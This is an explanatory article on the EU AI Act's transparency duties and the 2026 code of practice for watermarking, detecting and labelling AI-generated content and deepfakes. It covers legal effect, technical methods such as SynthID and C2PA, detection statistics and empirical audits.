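# The EU AI Act's code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and its voluntary codes of conduct

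## What the AI Act requires for AI-generated content, and what signing the code changes

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a small number of practices, sets strict requirements for AI systems in uses it lists as high-risk, places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and requires transparency about AI-generated content. It applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

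The Act states some of these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to codes that companies may choose to sign. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* ("the transparency code") by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) is one of these codes and covers the marking and labelling of content that AI has made or altered. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 June 2026. The Act also encourages codes of conduct, in which organisations take on requirements that the law does not impose on them.

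### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 sets out the duties behind the transparency code. Some apply to providers and others to deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes. Private individuals who make pictures for fun are neither providers nor deployers.

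| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious; certain systems that the law authorises for use against crime |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-made or AI-altered | Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the input; crime-fighting systems as above |
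| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Crime-fighting systems as above |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-made or AI-altered text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest | Text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; lighter disclosure for evidently artistic works; uses that the law authorises against crime |
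| 50(5) | Both | Give this information clearly, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure | |

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Here, marking means the machine-readable sign that the provider adds to the content, and labelling means the notice that the deployer adds for people to see or hear. The transparency code covers only paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 of Article 50, so it does not cover chatbot notices or emotion recognition.

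Article 50(2) requires providers' technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as this is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. People wanted a code because providers cannot tell from this wording alone whether a metadata tag is enough, or how much cropping and compression a watermark has to survive.

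A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For small and medium-sized enterprises, the cap is the lower of the two figures, and a 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the category. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% are for prohibited practices, not missing marks. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, corrects earlier coverage on this point.

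### Codes, guidelines and standards

Lawyers call this arrangement co-regulation. The law sets the duty, private parties or experts help write the detail, and a public body assesses the result. A code of practice under the AI Act is an EU-level text, produced in this way, that details how to meet a binding duty. Everyone the duty covers must meet it, even if they choose not to sign the code.

The Commission writes its guidelines alone, unlike the code, and uses them to set out how it interprets the law. For Article 50, the guidelines mainly deal with who and what the duties cover, while the code mainly deals with how to carry them out. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference when they check compliance.

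A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than either. European standardisation organisations draft it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. The Act gives this effect to standards for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not for Article 50, where technical standards count only as a sign of the state of the art. A provider therefore cannot obtain a presumption of conformity for a watermark by signing the code or in any other way. Common technical standards for marking are still in preparation, according to 凤凰网.

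Codes of conduct under Article 95 differ from all of these in having no binding duty behind them.

### How the transparency code came about

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, opened a call for participants on 4 September 2025 and started the drafting on 5 November, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*. It appointed six independent experts to lead the work and write the drafts. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on providers and Anja Bechmann the group on deployers, each with two vice-chairs. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that more than 180 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states commented.

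The first draft of the code appeared on 17 December 2025, with comments open until 23 January 2026. The second appeared on 5 March, with comments open until 30 March. The final text followed on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duties began to apply. It contains four commitments for providers and four for deployers.

A code of practice gets its legal effect from an adequacy assessment, an official finding that it covers the duties it was written for. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion a day later. The final guidelines came out on 20 July. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of that month, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

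### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU was amending the AI Act while the code was being assessed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI omnibus, is dated 8 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The duties took effect six days later.

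Its most visible effect on Article 50 was a grace period until 2 December 2026 for providers to comply with the marking duty if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. An image generator released in 2025 had four extra months, while one released in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day. Deployers got no extension, so they have had to label deepfakes since August. Outputs that were already available before 2 August do not need to be marked or labelled retroactively, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

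The omnibus also simplified the adequacy procedure. Previously the AI Office and the AI Board each had to assess a code, and the Commission could then approve it by an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the member states' supervision. Under the new Article 50(7), the Commission makes and publishes a single assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The two findings in July, the Commission's first, look like the old procedure. The Commission expects a single assessment to have the same legal effects, so the difference should matter little to signatories.

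The third change concerns enforcement. A market surveillance authority, normally a national public body, usually checks compliance with the Act and enforces it. Under the amended Article 75(1), however, the AI Office has exclusive competence over systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and over systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The AI Office will normally oversee a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, while a national authority will normally oversee an image app that a start-up has built on another company's model.

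National authorities still supervise deployers, unless the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. If a newspaper publishes an unlabelled deepfake made with a large provider's tool, its national authority handles the missing label and the AI Office handles any missing watermark. If a national authority suspects a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can only refer the matter to the Office, which has four months to announce whether it will act.

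The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose the fines described above. It can also accept commitments from a company under investigation and make them binding. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

### The December deadline

The grace period ended on 2 December 2026. Coverage that day was mostly about the rule itself and the size of the fines, but some of it dealt with a separate ban that took effect at the same time, on AI systems that produce sexualised deepfakes without consent (Euronews, *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026). In Hungary, Gábor (2026) asked in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* whether students and businesses who use AI had anything to fear. The marking duty binds the provider rather than these users, although a business that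 publishes deepfakes has had its own duty since August.

Some providers had acted well before the deadline. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) that Anthropic had set out by late August how it would mark the text of its Claude models. 凤凰网 reported that a Polish office with powers to inspect, order corrections and fine had started work on 28 October. It is too early to know how many older systems met the deadline, and a company's announcement that it marks its output is weak evidence that the marks work.

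### What "voluntary" means here

Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission confirms that not signing does not breach the Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, as the law firm Morais Leitão points out. Signing changes only how a company proves that it complies with them.

The July assessment, quoted by Reed Smith, another law firm, says signatories may rely on the code as the recognised EU-wide instrument for Article 50(2), (4) and (5), whichever authority supervises them. But it adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The practical benefit of signing is in enforcement. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. Reed Smith adds that authorities may treat adherence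 as a mitigating factor when they set a fine.

Companies that do not sign the code have to show that their own measures are adequate. The European Commission warns that they may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's, and that they may receive more requests for information. The code therefore affects companies that never signed it. Bontcheva and colleagues use "will" for measures that a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50, and "encouraged" and "may" for optional ones. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to the Act. Both statements can be true only if the "will" measures express what Article 50 already requires, in which case a non-signatory that falls short of them would have to explain how it still complies.

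A signatory's legal position is less firm than the Commission's promotional pages suggest. Article 53(4) expressly allows providers of general-purpose models to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but Article 50 has no such provision. Article 50(7) only has the Commission assess whether adherence to the code is adequate to ensure compliance, and a Commission opinion is not binding under the EU treaties. A national court could interpret Article 50(2) differently, though it would probably want good reasons.

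Legal scholarship from before the omnibus had already ranked codes of practice below harmonised standards. On this reading, an officially approved code helps a company demonstrate compliance, but authorities still judge each case on its facts. It was unclear what counted as approval, because the old Article 56(6) provided for both an adequacy assessment and an implementing act that could give a code "general validity" within the Union, a phrase the Act did not define. The proposed answer was that the assessment was enough for the ordinary effect, while general validity would make the code the only accepted way of showing compliance, for signatories and everyone else. On this view, the Commission should therefore grant general validity only to a code that had proved itself and had no adequate rival.

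The omnibus has largely confirmed the first half of that reading but made the second half obsolete. The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, and with it the power to give them general validity. Their reason was that codes "have limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Older Commission pages still describe the abolished procedure. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may still set common rules by implementing act, which would bind signatories and non-signatories alike. It has found this code adequate, so it would first have to revise that view, perhaps at one of the reviews that the AI Office plans at least every two years.

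### Three test cases

If a signatory's watermark disappears when users crop an image and save it again, the company can still be investigated, and it remains responsible even if it bought the watermark from a specialist supplier. But the failure is not necessarily a breach. The law requires only what is technically feasible, and the code itself calls for two layers of marking in most media because no single technique meets all four requirements. An authority would want to know whether the company had tested and monitored its marks as it promised, and whether a sturdier technique was available at reasonable cost. Accepted benchmarks do not exist yet, so, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* observes, providers will at first rely on their own testing methods. Good test records and a quick repair would therefore help the company's case considerably. A company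 that had skipped the tests would have visibly broken a public promise, and its signature would not help it.

In either case, any fine would be for breaching Article 50(2), not for breaching the code. By contrast, if the AI Office makes a company's commitments binding during an investigation, breaking them is itself punishable.

A provider that refuses to sign the code but marks its output just as well complies with the law. Proving that its marking is as good is difficult because there is no common benchmark, and the obvious comparison is with the code it declined to sign. A signatory that prefers an unusual technique faces much the same task, because Bontcheva and colleagues accept alternatives only if the company can prove to the authorities that they perform at least equally well. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, documented internal tests may serve as proof, subject to the authorities'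 review. The substantive requirements are therefore similar for both companies, and the non-signatory's extra burden is mostly paperwork and uncertainty.

The size of that burden depends on who supervises the company. The European Commission warns that different market surveillance authorities will assess non-signatories individually. The omnibus has removed most of that risk for providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, because the AI Office is now their sole supervisor whether or not they sign. Deployers and smaller firms that build on other companies' models therefore have a stronger reason to sign for the sake of legal certainty across the EU.

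The European Commission also allows a company to sign only one of the code's two sections, but not to pick individual commitments within a section. Many organisations need only one. A broadcaster that only uses AI tools, for example, has no marking duty and so does not need the provider section. A firm that sells a video generator and also runs advertising campaigns with deepfakes has duties under both sections. If it signs only the provider section, it can rely on the code for its watermarks, but like any non-signatory, it must show by other means that the labels on its advertisements satisfy Article 50(4). The Commission invites such firms to sign both sections, but the Act does not penalise them for signing only one.

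## How AI providers mark their output and make it detectable

A provider that signs Section 1 of the transparency code makes four commitments: to mark its system's output, to offer a way to detect the marks, to ensure that marking and detection work well enough to meet Article 50(2), and to test and document the results. Companies that only supply models or marking tools to others may also sign this section, according to the European Commission. The table separates the measures that Bontcheva and colleagues treat as necessary for compliance from those they leave optional.

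| Commitment | Signatories will | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marking | Apply signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark; preserve metadata marks on files that users feed in; forbid tampering with those marks in their terms of use; keep out of the market for tools that defeat marks | Fingerprint or log output; record the names of the system and its provider; offer users a button that adds a visible label |
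| 2. Detection | Offer a detector for every kind of mark they use; show which kind of mark a result rests on; delete submitted content after the check | Add forensic detection for content that has lost its marks; publish guides to reading the results |
| 3. Quality | Make marking and detection effective, reliable, robust and interoperable | Invest in research, benchmarks and standards |
| 4. Testing and compliance | Test before release and regularly afterwards; document the process; train staff; cooperate with authorities | Bring in independent experts; test under a regulator's supervision |

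### Two layers of marking

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. Signatories use it to record whether AI made or altered the content, and they sign the record digitally. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the signed record, the check fails. Bontcheva and colleagues name no product, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA fits their description. C2PA is an open industry standard for recording where a file came from, and some cameras and photo editors use it.

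A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the provider changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find.

Signatories apply both metadata and a watermark to audio, images and video, and to text in a file format such as PDF or Word, because neither layer is enough alone. Metadata can hold detailed information that any compatible program can read, but it disappears whenever software writes a new file without copying it. A watermark stays with the content, but it usually holds little information, and often only the provider's own detector can read it.

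Free-form text, such as a chatbot reply that a user copies into an email, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. No mark is needed for text of up to 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces), which is about 150 English words.

The other exception covers physical products that generate mainly instructive output in a closed environment. A factory machine that displays generated repair instructions on its own screen might qualify. One layer of marking is enough for these products if technical safeguards stop the output from leaving the product.

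Fingerprinting and logging work without changing the content. To fingerprint an image, a provider computes and stores a compact description of it, then later compares suspect images with the stored descriptions. Logging means keeping a record of the output. Signatories may add either technique but cannot rely on it alone, and they must give users control over what is logged and for how long.

### One image, from generator to detector

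Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded street. Before the image leaves the system, the provider writes a signed record into its metadata and a watermark into its pixels, and a detector would find both.

If a friend who receives the picture takes a screenshot and posts it, the phone creates a new file without the signed record. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, format conversion and re-saving among the ordinary ways files lose their metadata. The watermark is more likely to survive because the screenshot reproduces the pixels, though not perfectly. Google DeepMind intends its SynthID family of watermarks to stay readable after cropping, compression, filtering and screenshots, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining SynthID*.

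A journalist then uploads the screenshot to the provider's detector. The detector finds no metadata but does find the watermark, and it reports that AI made the image, citing the watermark as the basis. She can download a signed copy of the result for her records. If she had tried another company's detector first, it would probably have found no mark it could read, so a clean result doesn't prove that an image wasn't made by AI.

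A screenshot does not keep the original image file's metadata, so metadata alone cannot link the screenshot to its source. Anthropic describes a C2PA metadata record for the image files that its Claude models produce but mentions no pixel watermark, so a screenshot of a Claude-made chart would apparently carry no mark.

### Who can use the detectors

Detectors must be free, although a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Authorities, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get free access with no limit on volume. The general public gets access wherever it may encounter the content. A company whose system serves only a closed professional setting can limit access to the detector to people in that setting.

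Forensic detection looks for traces of AI in content that carries no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues judged it too immature to meet the legal requirements, so it remains optional. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) supports their caution for a related task, identifying from the picture alone which model made a re-encoded video. Different vendors' models could be told apart well, but results fell to near chance between tiers of the same model version.

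### How a text watermark works

A language model writes each token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence which token is drawn.

A simple scheme, not any company's own, illustrates the principle. At each step, the key and the preceding words select half of the vocabulary, and the system slightly favours that half. The selection changes at every step, so no single word looks suspicious and the text reads normally. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the selections and count how many words fall in the favoured half.

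Text from another source should land there about half the time, like a tossed coin. If g of T tokens are favoured ones, the detector computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T/2 is the number of favoured tokens expected by chance, and √(T/4) is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that number. If 60% of the tokens are favoured, a passage of 200 tokens has 120 favoured tokens where 100 are expected, and z is about 2.8. A passage of 1,000 tokens has 600 where 500 are expected, and z is about 6.3. Longer passages give much stronger evidence because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length.

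An unmarked passage of 200 tokens reaches a z-score of 2.8 by luck roughly once in 400 cases, while the chance of reaching 6.3 is below one in a billion. A university that checked 100,000 honest essays of that length and treated 2.8 as proof would accuse about 250 innocent students. Requiring a z-score of 4 would cut false alarms to roughly one in 30,000, but the university would then catch only about one in nine marked passages of 200 tokens, compared with 99% of those with 1,000 tokens.

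Real text doesn't follow the statistics of coin tosses because quotations and stock phrases repeat, so a provider has to measure its error rate instead of calculating it from the formula. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) add in *Watermarking* that human writing can overlap statistically with a model's output and that ordinary edits weaken the signal. They propose calibrating detectors on sample texts to guarantee error limits, provided that new texts resemble the samples.

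Because of these weaknesses, signatories may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. An expert can weigh a middling score alongside other evidence, while a suspicious employer might treat it as proof. Signatories must lift the restriction when more reliable methods become the state of the art. Until then, people who face a false accusation may be unable to run the test themselves.

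### Claude's watermark and the dispute over quality

Claude is the best-documented case since the duties began. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method for text. The system draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, scores each using the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament between them (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Unlike the illustrative scheme, it has no favoured half. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as good as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards.

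The watermark depends on Claude having a choice of words, and short answers, factual statements and computer code offer little choice. If Claude corrects only the punctuation of a human text, the mark may be too faint to detect, whereas a translation carries it throughout because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own releases could give the releases an AI signature. Anthropic accepts that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not that it was the author.

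By early December Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models. It had opened the text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and to some businesses with their own duties. OpenAI was preparing an invisible mark for ChatGPT's text in the EU, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026).

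Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement, and some users cancelled their subscriptions. Critics argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. According to Uuk's account of a Euractiv report, Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi, another of the code's drafters, agreed.

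Researchers have measured a small loss of text quality from watermarking schemes that favour part of the vocabulary, which supports the critics' objection. The objection does not apply to SynthID-Text in the configuration that vendors report using, because any single response is as likely to appear with the watermark as without it. However, with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike.

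Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one watermarked response and two unmarked ones from different random starting points, to see how much ordinary responses vary. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. The watermark changed perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the starting point changed it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge showed almost no preference between watermarked and unmarked responses. On 364 programming problems, the watermark had no measurable effect on Gemma's success rate but lowered Llama's from 63.8% to 60.7%.

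The watermark did much worse on detection than on quality. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. The illustrative scheme would have caught about 70% and 95% at those lengths. On code, the detector barely beat chance, and at least a quarter of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. Commercial systems may do better, since Nemecek and colleagues used small models and a simpler detector than the trained one that is also available. Still, these figures suggest that a watermark is worth adding at 200 tokens but that a detector can't settle a dispute about a text that short.

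Outsiders cannot run the same experiment on Claude, because Anthropic has released no matching outputs with and without the watermark. They also cannot confirm Anthropic's assurance that the watermark identifies no user. The published method embeds no personal information, but a company could tell customers apart by giving each one a separate key, and outsiders would not notice. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that independent auditors need access to how companies manage their keys.

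### The four legal tests

Bontcheva and colleagues turn the four requirements of Article 50(2) into tests of a provider's marks and detectors as a whole, so one mark or detector can make up for another's weakness.

A solution is effective if people can access and understand the detection results. Reliability means accuracy on unaltered content of different lengths, sizes and subjects, including content from other sources that the detector should not flag. To be robust, marks and detectors must withstand ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as well as deliberate attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto content where it does not belong. For text, ordinary processing includes paraphrasing and translation, which current watermarks cannot reliably withstand. Signatories have to meet this requirement only as far as is technically feasible.

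In a study of images and video, the European Commission (2026) found trade-offs among effectiveness, interoperability, privacy, accessibility and cost. For example, a detector that anyone can download and inspect is convenient for newsrooms, but attackers can study it too.

The code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must test under conditions that resemble real use, but for now each company uses its own benchmarks, which makes their figures hard to compare. If one company reported its detection rate on long essays and another on short replies, the second could look worse even if its watermark were better.

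Interoperability has a date. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of these ways:

- a common access method that routes a query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

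Fact-checkers currently have to upload an image by hand to each provider's system separately, IPTC notes. Google took a step towards a shared service on 7 October, when it opened a public detector for content from its own tools and those of industry partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector covers four companies and bars bulk queries, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google would therefore need another route for the journalists and researchers who should get unlimited checks under the code. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID, but worries about adding rules while the technology is still changing.

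Metadata is the layer for which the code already regards standards as established, but tools that check files against the same standard can still disagree. Golaszewski et al. (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, ran widely used C2PA checkers on the same images and found that one could accept a file that another rejected.

### How much content carries marks, and what survives

Before the duties applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). They made at least two images with each, inspected the metadata, ran the available detectors and read the documentation. Nineteen systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with Gemini using both. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models had marks,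 compared with only 11 of the other 40. Apps built on another company's model often lacked the mark that the model's maker used in its own product, which helps explain why the code encourages model makers to build watermarks into the model.

Measurements since August 2026 were taken during the grace period for older systems. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September and found machine-readable signals in 15. The improvement on the earlier 38% is smaller than it seems, because the sample consisted of prominent tools, most of which resemble the group that already scored eight out of ten. Only Gemini, OpenAI's tool and Runway had both signed metadata and a watermark that the researchers could read. Others may have used watermarks that have no public detector.

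The same researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI content. An earlier audit by Indicator, an investigative news site, had found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, though it covered a different set of platforms and tools. When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their files again where the platforms allowed it, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read remained. The result supports the case for a second layer, since ordinary sharing can remove metadata, much as the screenshot did in the example above.

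Marks are also of little use without a working detector. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 large AI providers and ran 243 tests, reported on 12 August in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images its own tool had made. The EU grace period still had almost four months to run, so some of the missing detectors may have appeared since, but a Californian law already required large providers to offer one.

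## When and how deepfakes and AI-written text must be labelled

Deployers have to label deepfakes and some AI-written text themselves, because the machine-readable marks that providers add do not inform an audience. Section 2 of the transparency code covers how to do this. Whether a particular video or article needs a label depends on the Act's definitions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed reading of those definitions, but they do not bind the courts.

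### Who has to label

At a newspaper, the deployer is the publisher, not the individual journalist. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency is not a deployer. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights this point about advertising as one of the clarifications since the May draft.

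The exemption for private individuals does not cover someone who regularly earns money from posting deepfakes. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, but the European Commission strongly encourages them to keep existing labels.

### What counts as a deepfake

Content is a deepfake only if it meets all four parts of the definition. One part is resemblance, which requires a high degree of similarity in distinctive features but not an exact copy.

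To count as a deepfake, content must also resemble something "existing". The European Commission reads this word broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. On a stricter reading, only imitations of identifiable people and real events would count, and an advertiser could avoid the label by using an AI-generated person who doesn't exist.

The third part lists persons, objects, places, entities and events. "Entities" here means animals and other living things, not organisations.

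Finally, the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how it was made, while truthfulness concerns the facts it conveys. The test is objective, so a deployer can make a deepfake without meaning to deceive anyone. The test also doesn't assume an "average viewer", so if children or elderly people will foreseeably see a video, it may be enough that it would fool them. Context can also keep content from counting as a deepfake. Cinema audiences don't expect every background to be real, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is not a deepfake, but a fully AI-generated actor probably is. Correcting colours or removing a passer-by usually doesn't make an image a deepfake, though substantially changing the background of a news photograph may.

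The European Commission counts realistic AI avatars as persons, so a realistic but invented person in an advertisement needs a label. One of the Commission's examples is a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers demonstrate a product. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label, as long as it does not mislead people about the car.

An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not need a deepfake label. The Commission gives this example and explains that the image falls outside the definition because such creatures do not exist and it has no potential to mislead. However, the deployer has to assess the content as a whole, so a mythical creature might not be enough to exempt an image that also showed a well-known building convincingly on fire.

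Rijsbosch and colleagues applied the definition to 500 social media posts. They judged that 177 were wholly or partly generated or manipulated, but that only 75 of these were deepfakes. Two researchers independently assessed most of the posts, and their agreement on the main questions was moderate to substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They report that where to draw the line remained highly subjective, especially for videos that mix real and AI-made segments. Deployers have an easier task in one respect, because they know how they made their content.

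### Text on matters of public interest

AI-written text needs a label if it meets three conditions. First, the deployer must have published it, meaning that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, whether or not they pay. Internal company documents and messages to a small private group don't count as published. Second, the text's purpose must be to inform people by conveying knowledge, opinions or facts. Third, it must concern a matter of public interest, which the European Commission takes to include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development open to public debate.

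The duty to label text covers more than news. It applies to an AI-altered lifestyle article on diets and disease, and to a listed company's report to investors. It does not apply to a fantasy novel, or to a product description that makes no claims about matters such as health or safety. Nor does it apply to a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, because the summary is not published. Text that a deployer generated before 2 August 2026 but published later needs a label.

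Human review and editorial responsibility together remove the need for a label. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

If an editor has only skimmed an AI-written news summary, the publisher must either label it or have someone check it properly, because the European Commission expressly rules out "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". Even a careful review no longer counts if an AI system makes substantive changes to the text afterwards.

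It may be hard to prove that an editor only skimmed a text. Under Commitment 4 of the code, media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff assigned to review. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* interprets this as requiring documented workflows rather than assertions. But the code does not require a record of each review, so an authority that asks about one summary may find a sound policy but no record of what the editor did. The best available evidence might then be an implausibly high number of articles per editor.

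### What the label looks like

The main element of a visible label is the capital letters "AI", both the same height. Signatories can choose the size, colour and typeface as long as people can read and recognise the label. They use the English abbreviation unless a national language law prevents it.

The AI Office has designed an EU icon that anyone may use for free. One version adds the word "generated", for content made entirely by AI, and another adds "modified", for content that AI has partly changed. A basic version leaves room for a deployer's own text or for an interactive layer with more detail. The icon is optional, and a signatory can use its own label if the label follows the same specifications. Bontcheva and colleagues report that in user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified".

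| Content | Where and when the label appears |
|---|---|
| Image | On the image, where nothing covers it, for example in the top right corner |
| Video | At the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks |
| Audio | As a short spoken notice at the start, in the language of the content or in English, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate; also as an icon if the device has a screen |
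| Text | Above the text, near the headline, or in the publication details at the beginning |
| Deepfakes used only within an organisation | In the interface or the room, before staff see the content |

Each new viewer must be informed by their first exposure. Video labels have to reappear because someone who joins a live stream halfway through has missed the label at the start. Viewers must also be able to see the label without clicking.

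Deployers may use a platform's own labelling tool to meet their duty, but they should check where the tool puts the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. The rest appeared only in the post's description.

Signatories and their trade associations may publish good practices for their own sector, as long as these are available online and fully consistent with the code. For example, broadcasters could agree on how often the icon should reappear during a live programme. A voluntary task force is due to develop the icon further, including a version for audio.

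Signatories also document how they label content, in proportionate detail. This documentation covers artistic works and may include real examples. Signatories correct labelling mistakes without undue delay when someone reports them with good grounds.

### Artistic and satirical works

A deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs a label, but one that does not spoil the work. Because the work's nature must be evident, the ordinary rules apply if the audience could be unsure whether a clip is satire. If a work both informs and entertains, the European Commission gives priority to its informative side, so a documentary with a simulated historical speech will often need the full label.

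Under Commitment 3, the label keeps the ordinary design but can also appear beside the video frame, in the credits, on an exhibition leaflet or ticket, or on packaging. Bontcheva and colleagues mention end credits, but they also require disclosure by the first exposure, so opening credits are safer.

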